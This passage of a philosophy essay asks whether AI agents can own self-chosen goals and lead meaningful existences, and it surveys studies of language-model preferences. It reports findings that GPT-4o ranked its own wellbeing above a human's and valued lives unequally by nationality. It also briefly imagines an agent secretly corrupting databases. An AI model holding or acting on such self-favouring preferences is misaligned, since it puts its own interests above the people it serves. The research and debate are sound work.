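| 15% | 7.7 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 40% | 16.2 | 10.6 | 8.0 |

The bold policy is best in a quiet month, the cautious one in a turbulent month, and a single review in between. The best policy also depends on how long a review takes. If each review took six hours, an agent that reviewed every Monday would lose 24 hours, and even with a 40% chance of change it would do better to review once, for an expected loss of 14.6 hours. In all these cases the agent's terminal goal is a full record of the language, and only the firmness of its commitment to the timetable varies.

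## Can a goal be a system's own if its makers put it there?

A sceptic at the botanical institute has watched the plant-database agent work on its dictionary for a year. She says engineers trained the agent to look for projects, so when it found one, it was only doing what they had built it to do. She would say the same if it had deliberated for weeks and turned down three other projects, because the engineers also gave it its ability to deliberate.

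Stated this briefly, the objection would also imply that people's goals are not their own. Parents give a child her genes and her first language, and often hope she will turn out a certain way, yet few people think a grown woman's love of medicine belongs to her parents. Sartre's paper-knife illustrates the objection but isn't an argument for it. Sceptics can find better arguments in the philosophy of free will.

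### Nobody chooses the self that chooses

Galen Strawson, from whom Callard adapted her dilemma about self-creation, denies that anyone is ultimately responsible for what they do. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues roughly as follows:

1. When a woman acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally, including her desires and values.
2. So to be truly responsible for the action, she must be truly responsible for how she is, at least in the respects that matter.
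3. For that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and brought it about.
4. She could make such a choice only if she already had some principles of choice, such as preferences or ideals.
5. She must be responsible for those principles too, so she must have chosen them in the light of still earlier ones, and so on.
6. She would have to complete an infinite series of choices, which is impossible.

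Suppose the plant-database agent can retrain itself and decides to become more patient. It wants patience for the sake of the dictionary, it took up the dictionary because it tends to look for projects, and that tendency came from the engineers. Kate's choice of surgery traces back to her genes and upbringing in the same way. Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but how they do so depends on how they already were. If a random event in Kate's brain had tipped her towards surgery, that wouldn't have made the choice any more her own, only lucky or unlucky for her.

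Compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do, reject the second step. They say people are responsible for an act if nothing like a threat, a hypnotist's command or kleptomania made them do it. Strawson agrees that people can be responsible in this sense, but he means a stronger kind of responsibility, which would make it at least intelligible that eternal torment in hell could be a just punishment. Robert Kane suggests that people make themselves through difficult choices whose outcome nothing determines in advance. Strawson asks how an undetermined outcome could be to anyone's credit. Another reply is that the self is separate from a person's character and makes the final decision, but then the self must decide as it does because of how *it* is.

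In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman objects that some of our common-sense ideas about responsibility support the demand for self-creation while others contradict it. If he is right, Strawson cannot support his second step simply by appealing to common sense.

Even if the argument succeeds, it bears less on ownership than on punishment. Strawson himself observes that a desire can seem alien to someone only if she identifies with some of her other traits. Frankfurt's unwilling addict can disown his craving because of other things he wants, whether or not he is ultimately responsible for wanting them. So a goal can be an agent's own in an ordinary sense even though the agent did not make itself. If the sceptic insists that ownership requires self-creation, Kate has no goals of her own either.

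### A life planned in advance

The sceptic may reply that nobody planned Kate's career, whereas engineers designed the agent for a purpose. Alfred Mele's zygote argument is about an agent whose life somebody did plan. De Marco and Cyr retell a version of it in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Because she knows the laws and the complete state of the universe, she can create a zygote (a fertilised egg) that will grow into a man called Ernie, who will bring the event about.

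Ernie never notices any interference. Fischer, in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, quotes Mele's description of him as a mentally healthy, self-controlled man who deliberates reliably and has no relevant compulsions. The argument then goes:

1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free or responsible for anything he does.
2. Nothing relevant to freedom or responsibility distinguishes Ernie from ordinary people in a deterministic universe.
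3. So ordinary people in a deterministic universe are not free or responsible either.

The sceptic wants to accept the first premise and reject the second, so that the argument covers machines but not people. She then has to show that Diana's plan makes the difference. But suppose the same zygote had formed by chance and Ernie had lived exactly the same life. It is hard to see why his goals would be his own then but not when a goddess had planned them thirty years earlier. Mickelson suggests that Ernie lacks free will because he did not create himself in the right way. If so, the zygote argument leads back to Strawson's argument, which applies to everybody.

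Some philosophers think that the manipulator's relation to the action is what matters. De Marco and Cyr describe a case that challenges this view. Natalie is a gentle woman until a strange electromagnetic storm changes her values overnight, and the next day she kills her neighbour. No one manipulated Natalie, so anyone who would excuse her must have a different reason for doing so.

Diana also knows much more than any engineer. She foresees everything Ernie will do, whereas the institute expected tidy plant records and did not foresee the dictionary. If a designer's plan does deprive an agent of ownership of its goals, the sceptic has a stronger case about the database work, which the institute intended, than about the dictionary.

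### Accounts that ignore where a goal came from

Frankfurt thinks that the origin of a desire doesn't matter. Mele's *Moral Responsibility* (2025) quotes passages in which Frankfurt says that a person who is wholeheartedly behind a desire is responsible for acting on it however he came to have it, provided that it fits well enough with the rest of his psychology. Philosophers call such accounts structural because they depend only on how an agent's attitudes fit together when it acts. On such an account, Taylor's contented Sisyphus could own the desire that the gods put in his veins. Anthropic, an AI company, similarly claims that values a model acquires in training can be its own. On a structural account, the sceptic would have to ask whether the plant-database agent wants to be moved by its interest in the language, rather than what its engineers did.

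Mele's best-known objection compares two killers. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he enjoyed torturing animals but was not wholeheartedly behind it, so he set out to change that and succeeded. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until last night, when a team of psychologists erased the values that would have stopped her from killing and implanted Chuck's while she slept. They left her memory intact. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour George. She thinks it over, finds that the desire fits all her values, and kills him. Her relevant motives and values are now similar to Chuck's, yet many people judge that Chuck is responsible for killing and Sally is not.

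Frankfurt has to say that Sally is responsible. Michael McKenna makes this easier to accept by suggesting that she is as responsible as Chuck for the killing but responsible for fewer things overall, since Chuck is also responsible for the character he acts from. Defenders also point to new parents and religious converts, some of whom report radical changes they neither foresaw nor controlled, yet we still regard a new mother's love for her baby as her own.

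This comparison helps, but the new mother usually keeps most of her old values and can judge her new love by them. Sally can't do the same, because the psychologists removed the values that would have led her to object. On a structural account, her lack of inner conflict counts as a sign of ownership, even though the psychologists produced it.

### Accounts that require the right history

Mele concludes that an agent's history matters, and he describes one kind of history that rules out responsibility. An agent does not act freely, and is not responsible for the action, if all of the following are true:

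- For years, its values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
- It was responsible for having those values.
- Very recent manipulation, to which it did not consent and for which it was not responsible, suddenly and radically changed its values so that the action became attractive.
- As a result, it either could not bring itself to do otherwise or could do so only because of values that the manipulation had also produced.

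Sally meets all four conditions, assuming she had worked to become kind. Mele requires only that a responsible agent not have a history like hers. He doesn't require a good history, because of imaginary cases like Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult with beliefs, desires and values, and the power to shed any of those values. Mele is not sure such a being is possible. If she is, he thinks she could be responsible for the first thing she does.

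John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza think an agent must further take ownership of how it makes decisions. It does this by coming to see itself, from evidence, as someone whose choices have effects and whom others may reasonably praise or blame. Fischer still favours a positive condition of this sort in *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), where he also argues that compatibilists can answer the zygote argument.

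Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, apply Mele's earlier work to machines. They note that whenever philosophers say robots lack some capacity needed for responsibility, engineers can promise it in the next generation. So they suppose that a robot has consciousness and emotions, criticises its own values, and adopts those it thinks reasons best support. They argue that this robot might still not be autonomous, because autonomy depends partly on how the robot acquired these capacities. Mele had described pairs of people who are psychologically alike, but one acquired her values authentically and the other through manipulation.

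The comparison is weaker than it looks because no robot with long-standing values existed for the engineers to overturn, so the case doesn't meet Mele's four conditions. The robot's beginning is more like Athena's or Ernie's than like Sally's mid-life transformation. That doesn't prove the robot is autonomous, since Mele's conditions describe only one way of losing responsibility. But Hakli and Mäkelä still need to explain why an engineered start is worse than a natural one when nobody chooses either.

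### Which parts of training bypass the agent?

Many historical accounts rely on the idea of bypassing. Roughly, a change in values bypasses an agent if the agent's capacities to assess, keep or revise its values play no part in the change. The psychologists bypassed Sally, but a friend who persuaded her over several months to give up meat would not have, because she could have answered his arguments.

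Whether training bypasses an AI system therefore depends partly on what the system can already do. Many systems first learn from a very large number of examples, such as human-written texts, as a training program adjusts numbers inside the system to bring its outputs closer to the examples. At the start the system has no values and no capacity to assess any, so training has nothing to bypass. A small child is in a similar position when picking up her parents' habits. This is also why, as De Marco and Cyr point out, a bypassing account can't distinguish Ernie from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.

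Training by reward may come later, when the system can already reason about what is worth doing. Suppose the institute rewards the plant-database agent for showing an interest in orchids until it no longer cares about the language. The training makes this change whether or not the agent would approve. If the agent had values it could assess, this is a fairly clear case of bypassing. Parents also use rewards, but a girl they praise for practising the piano can usually ask herself whether she likes playing.

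Developers may also write principles for an agent, and how they use them matters. If the agent reads a principle, considers the reasons for it and could reject it, it is using its own capacities. If the developers use the principle only to score the agent's answers, the principle affects the agent as a reward does, and the reasons behind it may have no effect. In an intermediate case, the agent might judge its own answers against the principle, using its capacity to apply the principle but not its capacity to question it.

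Later reflection can make values that began in training partly the agent's own. Suppose the agent compares the dictionary with other projects, could drop it, and decides to keep it. That decision does little to make the goal its own if training also taught it to approve of whatever values it has. It does more if the agent has some values that did not come from the same change and sometimes uses them to reject others. Sally does not meet this condition, because she can judge her new desire only by the values that came with it.

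Training can also produce values that nobody intended. De Marco discusses similar cases, in which a natural force changes an agent as a manipulator might. He argues that these cases give people who care about bypassing no reason to focus on manipulators instead. On their view, a value the engineers did not intend may have bypassed the agent just as much as one they did.

### Wheeler on self-generated goals

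A system could avoid bypassing and still have no goals that it generated itself. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, starts from Margaret Boden's account of autonomy, which involves three aspects of control, each a matter of degree:

- *Experience:* the agent's own past has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, so two agents that started out alike may respond differently to the same thing.
- *Self-generation:* those mechanisms emerged from the agent's own workings, and nobody imposed them by design. In a well-known simulation, virtual birds flock although each one follows only three simple rules about its neighbours.
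- *Reflection:* the agent can examine those mechanisms and selectively change them.

The plant-database agent would meet these standards reasonably well. The old field notes influenced its interests, nobody wrote the dictionary project into its program, and it may be able to reconsider the project. Wheeler thinks a fully autonomous agent must also be able to arrive at its own life-plan and then adapt it in light of experience and evidence.

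Wheeler suggests that a machine might do this partly by Bayesian inference, a method of updating probabilities as evidence arrives. Some researchers think the brain uses something like it to acquire new desires and values as well as beliefs. Such inference may explain how an agent revises a plan, but evidence alone doesn't determine what is worth wanting. Wheeler also leaves open what makes a life-plan the agent's own. Answering that, he says, presumably requires a theory of the self.

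Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, is less worried about where an AI's values come from. Replying to Totschnig, she imagines an AI that makes paper clips until it judges that the world has enough, then switches to something that would serve humanity better. She thinks it might be fully autonomous even if its makers had imposed the value of serving humanity and it could never give that value up. Frankfurt could agree, since a mother can't simply decide to stop loving her child. But Dennis's AI would need to endorse the value, and its willingness to stop making paper clips does not show that it does.

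### How people take over goals from others

Psychologists have studied how people come to own goals that others gave them. The best-known account is Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory. A boy whose parents make him practise the piano may do it only to keep his pocket money, which the theory calls external regulation. If he practises because he would feel guilty otherwise, the pressure is now inside him, and his motivation is introjected. It becomes identified when he thinks practising is worthwhile, and integrated when this also fits his other values and his sense of who he is.

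Deci and Ryan count an integrated goal as self-determined even though it came from someone else. They don't think everyone goes through these steps in order, and they treat playing the piano for enjoyment as a separate, intrinsic kind of motivation. They also think people take over a goal more fully when others explain the reasons for it, acknowledge their feelings and leave them some choice. People who object to bypassing would recommend much the same.

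In the late 1990s, Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot studied self-concordant goals, meaning goals that fit a person's own interests and values. They asked students to list personal goals and rate how far they pursued each one for external, introjected, identified and intrinsic reasons. They then added the identified and intrinsic ratings and subtracted the other two. For example, if a student rated a goal 2 for external reasons, 6 for introjected, 7 for identified and 5 for intrinsic, its score would be (7 + 5) − (2 + 6) = 4.

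Sheldon and Elliot followed students over time and found that those with more self-concordant goals tended to put in more sustained effort and make more progress. Reaching such goals also improved their well-being more than reaching other goals did. The students had listed all these goals themselves, yet some scored low on self-concordance. So a person can set herself a goal and still feel that it isn't really hers, just as she can fully adopt a goal that began with her parents.

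These studies have limits even for humans. They relied largely on students' self-reports, and the researchers did not randomly assign the students' reasons, so other differences between the students may explain part of the result. Self-reports also can't detect bypassing. On the morning after her operation, Sally would probably report identified and intrinsic reasons for killing George. A trained AI system could likewise rate such reasons highly because it had learned to talk about its goals that way.

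### Where the objection leaves machines and people

The sceptic wanted to show that the dictionary can't be the agent's own project because engineers gave the agent its tendency to look for projects. Strawson's argument doesn't help her, because it applies to everyone. The zygote argument would help her only if a designer's plan made a difference by itself, and the case for that is not strong. If an artificial agent can endorse a goal, revise it for reasons and judge it by its other values, the fact that it has makers does not show that the goal is theirs. Whether any existing system can do these things is a separate question.

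Bypassing gives the sceptic a narrower objection. It also applies to people, but it matters more in practice for machines, because engineers can retrain an AI system whenever they like, while nobody knows how to replace Sally's values overnight. Suppose the agent has spent years weighing the dictionary against other projects and has kept choosing the dictionary. One weekend the institute retrains the agent to love sorting seed catalogues, and on Monday it sorts them wholeheartedly. The sceptic would have good reason to say that the new goal belongs to the institute.

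## Could a machine's existence be meaningful?

Suppose the sceptic concedes that the dictionary was the plant-database agent's own goal. Some years later, the agent has finished it. The last of the eleven speakers has died, and a few of their grandchildren are learning the language from the recordings. Someone at the institute remarks that the agent has had a meaningful existence.

She might mean only that the agent was useful, like the dehumidifier that kept the old field notes dry. She might mean that it achieved something valuable, since the agent, unlike the dehumidifier, had a goal and worked until it reached it. Or she might mean that its existence was meaningful for the agent itself, as a surgeon's life can be meaningful for the surgeon as well as for her patients.

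Philosophers have written very little about whether a machine's existence could be meaningful in any of these ways. When they write about AI and meaning in life, they mostly ask how AI will affect human lives, especially people's work, relationships and development of their abilities. If AI systems take over work that people find meaningful, those people may find nothing as good to replace it. John Danaher is more hopeful, because he thinks most people have reasons to hate their jobs and could find meaning in games instead. Philosophers also disagree about whether a person can have a meaningful friendship with a robot. Some say the robot would need a mind, while Danaher says it only needs to behave consistently as a friend does. The debate about friendship comes closest to the agent's case, but it is still about meaning in the human friend's life.

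The June 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether the existence of animals, infants and nations can be meaningful, but it does not discuss machines. Anyone applying the existing theories to a machine therefore has to extrapolate, and the debate on animals is the best place to start.

### Can animals have meaningful lives?

Most philosophers who have considered the question have said no. *Living Like a Dog* (Hauskeller, 2020) examines three prominent theories that exclude animals and finds none convincing. *Meaning in the lives of humans and other animals* (Purves and Delon, 2017) goes further and offers its own theory.

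Purves and Delon first argue that being useful is not enough to make a life meaningful. Viktor Frankl imagined an ape that researchers puncture again and again to make a life-saving serum. Purves and Delon add a rich heir who has spent his whole life in a vegetative state. His lawyers give his money to charity and save millions of people, and the donations would stop if he died. Aaron Smuts and Ben Bramble hold, roughly, that a life is meaningful if it makes the world better, so they would have to call the heir's life profoundly meaningful. Purves and Delon think it has no meaning because he never did anything and contributed only in the way a shovel can.

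On their theory, a life is meaningful in some way if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It contributes to a state of affairs that is worth pursuing for its own sake.
2. At least one of the individual's intentional actions causes that state of affairs or is part of it.

The words "part of it" allow for a composer whose symphony nobody ever performs, since writing it may be valuable in itself.

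The individual doesn't have to intend the good result. Alexander Fleming had not planned to discover an antibiotic when he found a mould that stopped bacteria from growing, but the discovery still made his life more meaningful. This makes another case, which Purves and Delon take from Wolf, harder to explain. A woman smokes marijuana all day, and the smoke happens to ease the pain of a neighbour with AIDS. She acts intentionally and does some good, yet this hardly seems to give her life meaning. Purves and Delon say the difference is effort, since Fleming spent weeks growing the mould to confirm the result.

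Animals can meet these conditions too. When chimpanzees near Bossou in Guinea cross busy roads, adult males position themselves to protect the females and young. The chimpanzees may be unable to reflect on their reasons, but Purves and Delon deny that meaning requires reflection. A woman who pulls a drowning child out of a pond without stopping to think has still done something meaningful. They also consider the work of dogs that sniff out explosives meaningful, although the dogs don't understand why it is important.

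The plant-database agent seems to do well by this theory. The record of the language is valuable, and the agent produced it through years of work. Purves and Delon suggest that behaviour counts as action if one can explain it by what the individual's internal states represent. The agent wrote to a speaker's niece because it had stored the information that she knew where her aunt lived, which at least looks like such an explanation.

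Effort is harder to apply to a machine. The agent made an effort if that means working persistently against obstacles, but it may never have made one if effort means a feeling of strain. Purves and Delon also say that the woman at the pond is "in conscious control" of her actions, and that she acts on an experience of the child as someone to be saved. They did not much need to separate the experience from the behaviour it produces, because few people doubt that chimpanzees experience things. Their opponents mainly doubt whether animals can think and plan well enough. The agent plans years ahead, but it is doubtful whether it experiences anything. Purves and Delon could therefore be right about chimpanzees without having settled whether a machine's existence can be meaningful.

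### Significance without purpose

Thomas (2018), in *Can Only Human Lives Be Meaningful?*, agrees that animals can have meaningful lives but thinks Purves and Delon demand too much. In his view, people use "meaningful" for at least two separate features of a life, significance and purposefulness, and either is enough to make a life meaningful. A life is significant if it produces or embodies something of great value, and purposeful if it is full of deliberate effort towards a goal.

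One of Thomas's examples is Smoky, a dog that an American corporal kept during the Second World War. She pulled a telegraph wire through a 70-foot pipe at an airfield, which saved the soldiers three days of digging at risk of being bombed. Her life was both purposeful and significant. Laika, the first animal to orbit the Earth, was largely under the control of the scientists who trained her. Her life may therefore have been significant without being purposeful, but Thomas still calls it meaningful.

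Thomas also imagines a person who spends a lifetime fighting an injustice and fails. After the person dies, their blood turns out to contain the cure for a terrible disease, which saves millions of people. He says one could reasonably name either the fight or the blood as what made this life meaningful.

On this view, even a fossil can have a meaningful existence if it reveals something important about human evolution. Purves and Delon treat such a result as a reason to reject a theory, but Thomas accepts it. Stevenson (2022) does too, arguing in *Anything Can Be Meaningful* that people's intuitions favour meaning for animals and even for objects. Thomas suspects that philosophers resist the idea because they want the kind of meaning a person can be proud of, and mistake it for the only kind. They may also assume that meaning has to benefit whatever has it. He replies that a person can love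 an object that doesn't benefit from being loved, and that an object's existence could likewise have meaning without benefiting the object.

Thomas is probably right that people use the word in both ways, but some of his evidence is weak. He quotes a remark that no star except the Sun is close enough to have "a meaningful effect on our lives." There, "meaningful" just means large enough to matter. The remark doesn't show that the Sun has what a despairing man thinks his life lacks.

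His view also makes it very easy for a machine's existence to be meaningful. If the field notes were important enough, the dehumidifier's existence was meaningful too. But an agent doesn't create this sort of meaning by setting itself an end, since the dehumidifier can have it without having any ends. Purposefulness is more relevant to the idea that the agent created meaning for itself. On Thomas's view, the agent's years of work on the dictionary could have made the agent's existence meaningful even if a fire had destroyed every recording.

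### Which conditions require consciousness?

Other theories add conditions that ask more, or less, of a machine's inner life.

Fulfilment is the hardest condition for a machine to meet. If it is a feeling, only a conscious being can have it. Wolf thinks it also involves seeing one's project as independently worthwhile, and a machine might make that judgement without feeling anything. Engineers could give the agent a satisfaction score that rises with every new entry, but a score isn't a feeling. Even if it were, they could fix the score at its maximum, and the agent would then be no better off than someone in Nozick's experience machine.

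Many philosophers, however, doubt that a meaningful life requires fulfilment. Purves and Delon imagine two versions of Martin Luther King who achieve the same things, one content and the other anxious and full of petty grudges. The anxious King is worse off, but his life doesn't seem less meaningful. Thomas makes the same point about Vincent van Gogh, who suffered from depression for most of his life. These examples show that a life can be meaningful without contentment, but they offer limited support for meaning in machines, because both men had plenty of experiences and their work presumably mattered to them.

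According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Frankfurt holds that life is meaningful just to the extent that a person cares about or loves something. Whether caring requires consciousness depends on whether it has to involve emotions. Caring in Frankfurt's sense doesn't, so an unfeeling agent might qualify. Other subjectivists tie meaning to reaching one's most important goals, or to judging that one has good reason to value something highly. It seems a system could do these things just by working in the right way.

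On Wolf's hybrid view, an agent that can't be attracted to anything gets no meaning from working on the dictionary. If attraction only adds to the meaning of worthwhile work, as Robert Audi and Thaddeus Metz think, such an agent's existence could still have some meaning, though less than if it loved the language.

If valuable achievement means reaching a worthwhile goal through skilled work, it seems to require only the right function. Metz asks for more, because he thinks that great meaning comes from directing one's rational nature towards the basic conditions of human existence. Purves and Delon object that a highly intelligent alien could then have no meaning in its life unless it took an interest in human beings. The plant-database agent would have an advantage over the alien, because it has spent years on human kinship and jokes. Metz could still deny that the agent has the right kind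 of rational nature.

A coherent life story doesn't obviously require consciousness either. Some philosophers think a life has more meaning when its early failures lead to later growth than when similar events occur in no particular order. A biographer could tell such a story about the agent, starting with the idle winter and the unanswered letters. Connie Rosati thinks the individual must also be able to reflect on its life as a whole, which she says animals cannot do. An agent with good records of its past might manage this better than a dog, though philosophers could dispute whether reading those records counts as reflecting on its life.

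But it is not always clear which events belong to a single machine's life. If the institute ran forty copies of the agent for a week and then deleted thirty-nine, or restarted the agent every morning with no memory of the day before, there might be no single life for the story to be about. An agent that ran forever would raise a different problem, because some philosophers argue that an endless life would lose its shape, like a novel that never finishes. Fischer thinks it could resemble a series of short stories. Purves and Delon don't think a meaningful life needs a coherent story. People who change their minds often and radically can still lead meaningful lives, and having a child or getting divorced can break up anyone's story.

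The least demanding condition is being loved, which a few philosophers now think can give a life some meaning. American soldiers in Iraq became extremely attached to a bomb-disposal robot they called Boomer. If being loved is enough to give any kind of thing some meaning, then Boomer's existence had some, regardless of what went on inside it.

### Meaningful for the agent itself

Purves and Delon say that the ape's contribution to the serum is not meaningful *for the ape*. Thomas thinks this can only mean that the ape doesn't benefit from contributing, and he replies that its life may still be meaningful. The distinction between meaning and benefit makes sense for the ape, at least, because the experiments hurt it and it would be better off without them.

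It's less clear that anything could be better or worse for the agent. Many people would say that nothing can be if the agent has no experiences. Its existence would then be meaningless in the way that the number 2 lacks heat, to use Purves and Delon's example. The number isn't cold either, because numbers can't be hot or cold. Someone who thinks that a being's good consists in reaching its goals could reply that the dictionary was good for the agent because the agent wanted to finish it.

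Nobody knows whether an artificial system could have experiences, because researchers have no agreed theory of consciousness and no accepted test for it in machines. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, a computer could in principle have it, but if it depends on being alive, better programming won't produce it. Asking a system whether it has feelings doesn't settle much, because one that learned to write from human texts can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

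### What choosing the end adds

Even if the agent's existence is meaningful, that may have little to do with the agent choosing the dictionary for itself. Purves and Delon consider Wolf's character the Blob, who does little but watch television and eat junk food. They argue that his life would be no more meaningful if he had carefully planned it because he knew it would give him the most pleasure. King's life, they argue, would have been no less meaningful if he had abandoned all his plans and joined the civil rights movement after a single encounter with white racists. If they are right, an agent needs neither a life plan nor much independence in choosing its ends for its existence to be meaningful. Correcting Latin names, which the institute told the agent to do, could then give its existence meaning in the same way as the dictionary did, though perhaps less of it.

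Nozick gave choice a larger role by connecting meaning with the capacity to shape one's life according to an overall plan, which goes well beyond taking up one project in one's spare hours. Subjectivists can also favour the dictionary because a meaningful life seems to be an authentic one, in which a person is true to what she cares about. If the agent cares about the language but corrects Latin names only because somebody told it to, the dictionary does more for the meaning of its existence.

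A self-chosen end can also make a life less meaningful. Some philosophers think that gratuitous cruelty or destruction takes meaning away from a life rather than just failing to add any. If the agent had spent its spare hours secretly corrupting other institutes' databases, it would still have chosen its own end, as it did with the dictionary. On this view, though, its existence would have had less meaning than if it had spent those hours rechecking the Latin names.

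## Do existing AI systems set goals of their own?

The plant-database agent is imaginary, but engineers have built real systems that pick goals nobody listed for them. Researchers have also left AI agents without a task to see what they do. Many existing systems choose what to work on next, but it is much harder to show that any of them has adopted a terminal goal on its own.

### Three levels of goal-setting

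In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels at which a robot can decide things for itself. At the lowest, someone gives the robot a goal and it works out how to achieve it. A vacuum cleaner might receive a reward for each clean patch of floor and learn an efficient route by trial and error. At the next level, a person still sets the overall goal, but the robot also sets sub-goals. If its owner wants tea, it might decide to practise opening the cupboard and pouring water, and combine the two skills later. At the highest level, open-ended learning, the robot has no particular task and keeps acquiring knowledge and skills for as long as it runs.

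Van Lier and colleagues point out that even this robot has an assignment, because its designers gave it the "meta-task" of learning as much as possible. They regard setting final goals as a feature of human or full autonomy and do not address it.

The designers do give up some control, though. They know what the robot will do if they program it to open the cupboard and take out a cup, but if they program it to practise whatever it is getting better at, they may have no idea which skills it will have in a year.

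### How an autotelic agent picks its goals

Autotelic agents, which generate goals and then train themselves to reach them, belong to the highest level. Designs vary, but a typical agent repeats five steps:

1. It represents possible goals in a form it can compare with results, such as the positions where a cup might end up.
2. It samples one of these goals.
3. It acts, using what it has learned so far.
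4. It scores the result, for example by how far the cup is from the target, and adjusts itself to do better next time.
5. It updates its record of how fast it is improving at each kind of goal, and becomes more likely to pick goals where this learning progress is high.

Suppose a robot arm sits at a table with a cup and a drawer, and a lamp is just out of reach. Its program picks goals in proportion to learning progress 80% of the time and evenly among all goals the other 20%, so that it doesn't abandon any goal too early. The figures below are invented.

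| Goal | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate | Learning progress | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide the cup | 90% | 90% | 0 | 5% |
| Open the drawer | 20% | 50% | 0.30 | 65% |
| Stack the cup on the drawer | 5% | 15% | 0.10 | 25% |
| Touch the lamp | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5% |

The arm mostly practises opening the drawer, because it has nothing left to learn about sliding the cup and is making no progress with the lamp. Once it can open the drawer reliably, its progress there falls to zero and it switches to stacking.

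Nobody gave the arm the goal of opening the drawer, but its makers decided how it represents goals, what counts as success, and that it should favour learning progress. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Is this machine playing?* that an engineered signal or generator still defines development in systems like this, whether the signal is learning progress, novelty or something else. If the makers had rewarded novelty instead, the same arm might have opened the drawer a few times and then stopped.

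A fixed drive doesn't by itself rule out having goals of one's own, since no child chose to be curious either. How the goals develop afterwards matters more. Kate started out wanting a career and came to value surgery for its own sake. The arm, by contrast, drops each goal when it stops improving at it, like an agent that would swap the dictionary for any other project that filled its spare hours. It also cannot evaluate whether learning is worthwhile.

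Programmers have given similar freedom to language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) describe an agent that receives prompts and feedback from a user but sets its own tasks. They concede that no agent is completely open-ended, because its implementation has limits. They want agents to behave in varied enough ways to *appear* to choose their own goals.

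A demonstration in *GenericAgent* (2026) is more like the plant-database agent's idle winter. After the user had been away for more than 30 minutes, the system began choosing its own work and continued overnight. However, it based its choices on built-in routines for patrolling and self-improvement, and its developers allowed only inspection, reporting, making tools and reversible maintenance. In the plant-database agent's position, such a system would probably have spent the winter on routine maintenance, such as checking for duplicate orchid records.

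### Do language models have preferences of their own?

A language model might also pick up unintended aims in training. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such aims by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500. The outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to answer A or B, and the researchers swapped the order of the options in case a model favoured one letter.

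They then looked for a utility function that would account for the answers. Since a model doesn't always answer the same question in the same way, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much the utility fluctuates. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 1.0, another outcome has 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.5, the result is Φ(0.6), so the model should pick the parrot about 73% of the time.

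A set of utilities predicted models' answers better as the models got larger, whereas it could not have predicted haphazard answers well. The largest models had a less than 1% chance of preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. They also seemed to value some outcomes as means to others, because they tended to rate an intermediate situation higher when it was more likely to lead to a better ending. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities.

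Some of the preferences were disturbing. Those of OpenAI's GPT-4o weighted one Japanese life the same as roughly ten American lives and ranked the model's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models.

OpenAI presumably did not intend GPT-4o to rank nationalities, but that doesn't mean the model chose this preference for itself. The researchers found that large models had similar preferences, and they suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text. A model can absorb a preference this way without ever having considered whether to hold it.

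The results held up when the researchers rephrased the questions, translated them or put unrelated text in front of them. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the task the model was doing. Five models made choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. Their broad priorities across 50 outcomes stayed much the same, but the finer rankings varied a great deal. The rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47, enough to turn a rate of ten lives to one into about four to one or twenty-five to one.

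Trhlik and colleagues also cite a system card, Anthropic's report on one of its models, in which the model's preferences changed substantially depending on who asked and how. That test covered only one family of models and a narrow scenario.

A defender of *Utility Engineering* could say that a model writing a video script picks whatever suits the script, just as a novelist gives her characters opinions she doesn't share. That is reasonable, but it makes it harder to know when the model is giving its own opinion. The answers that models gave without a task formed another distinct pattern rather than an average of their other answers, so answering a bare questionnaire may be just one more kind of writing.

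### Preferences that do not motivate

A model might not act on its preferences, even if its ranking of outcomes is stable. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences, then had them write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The model read that if it won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which it had ranked either highly or near the bottom. A panel of AI judges compared writing for a high-ranked outcome with writing for a low-ranked one, without knowing which was which.

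If the models had cared about the outcomes, they should have written better for the ones they preferred. The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The models were capable of better writing, since their pieces won 76.8% of the time when the researchers added a plea for a strong performance. They also didn't ignore the prize. When it was something harmful that developers usually train models to avoid, they wrote worse than when there was no prize, and won only 40.5% of the time.

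Watson distinguished what a person values from what moves them, and these models seem to have something like values but little motivation. But Zhou and Ackerman tested only the quality of writing, and they mention earlier research in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. So the preferences show up in what models say and recommend, but there is little sign that models work harder for the outcomes they prefer.

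### Agents left without a task

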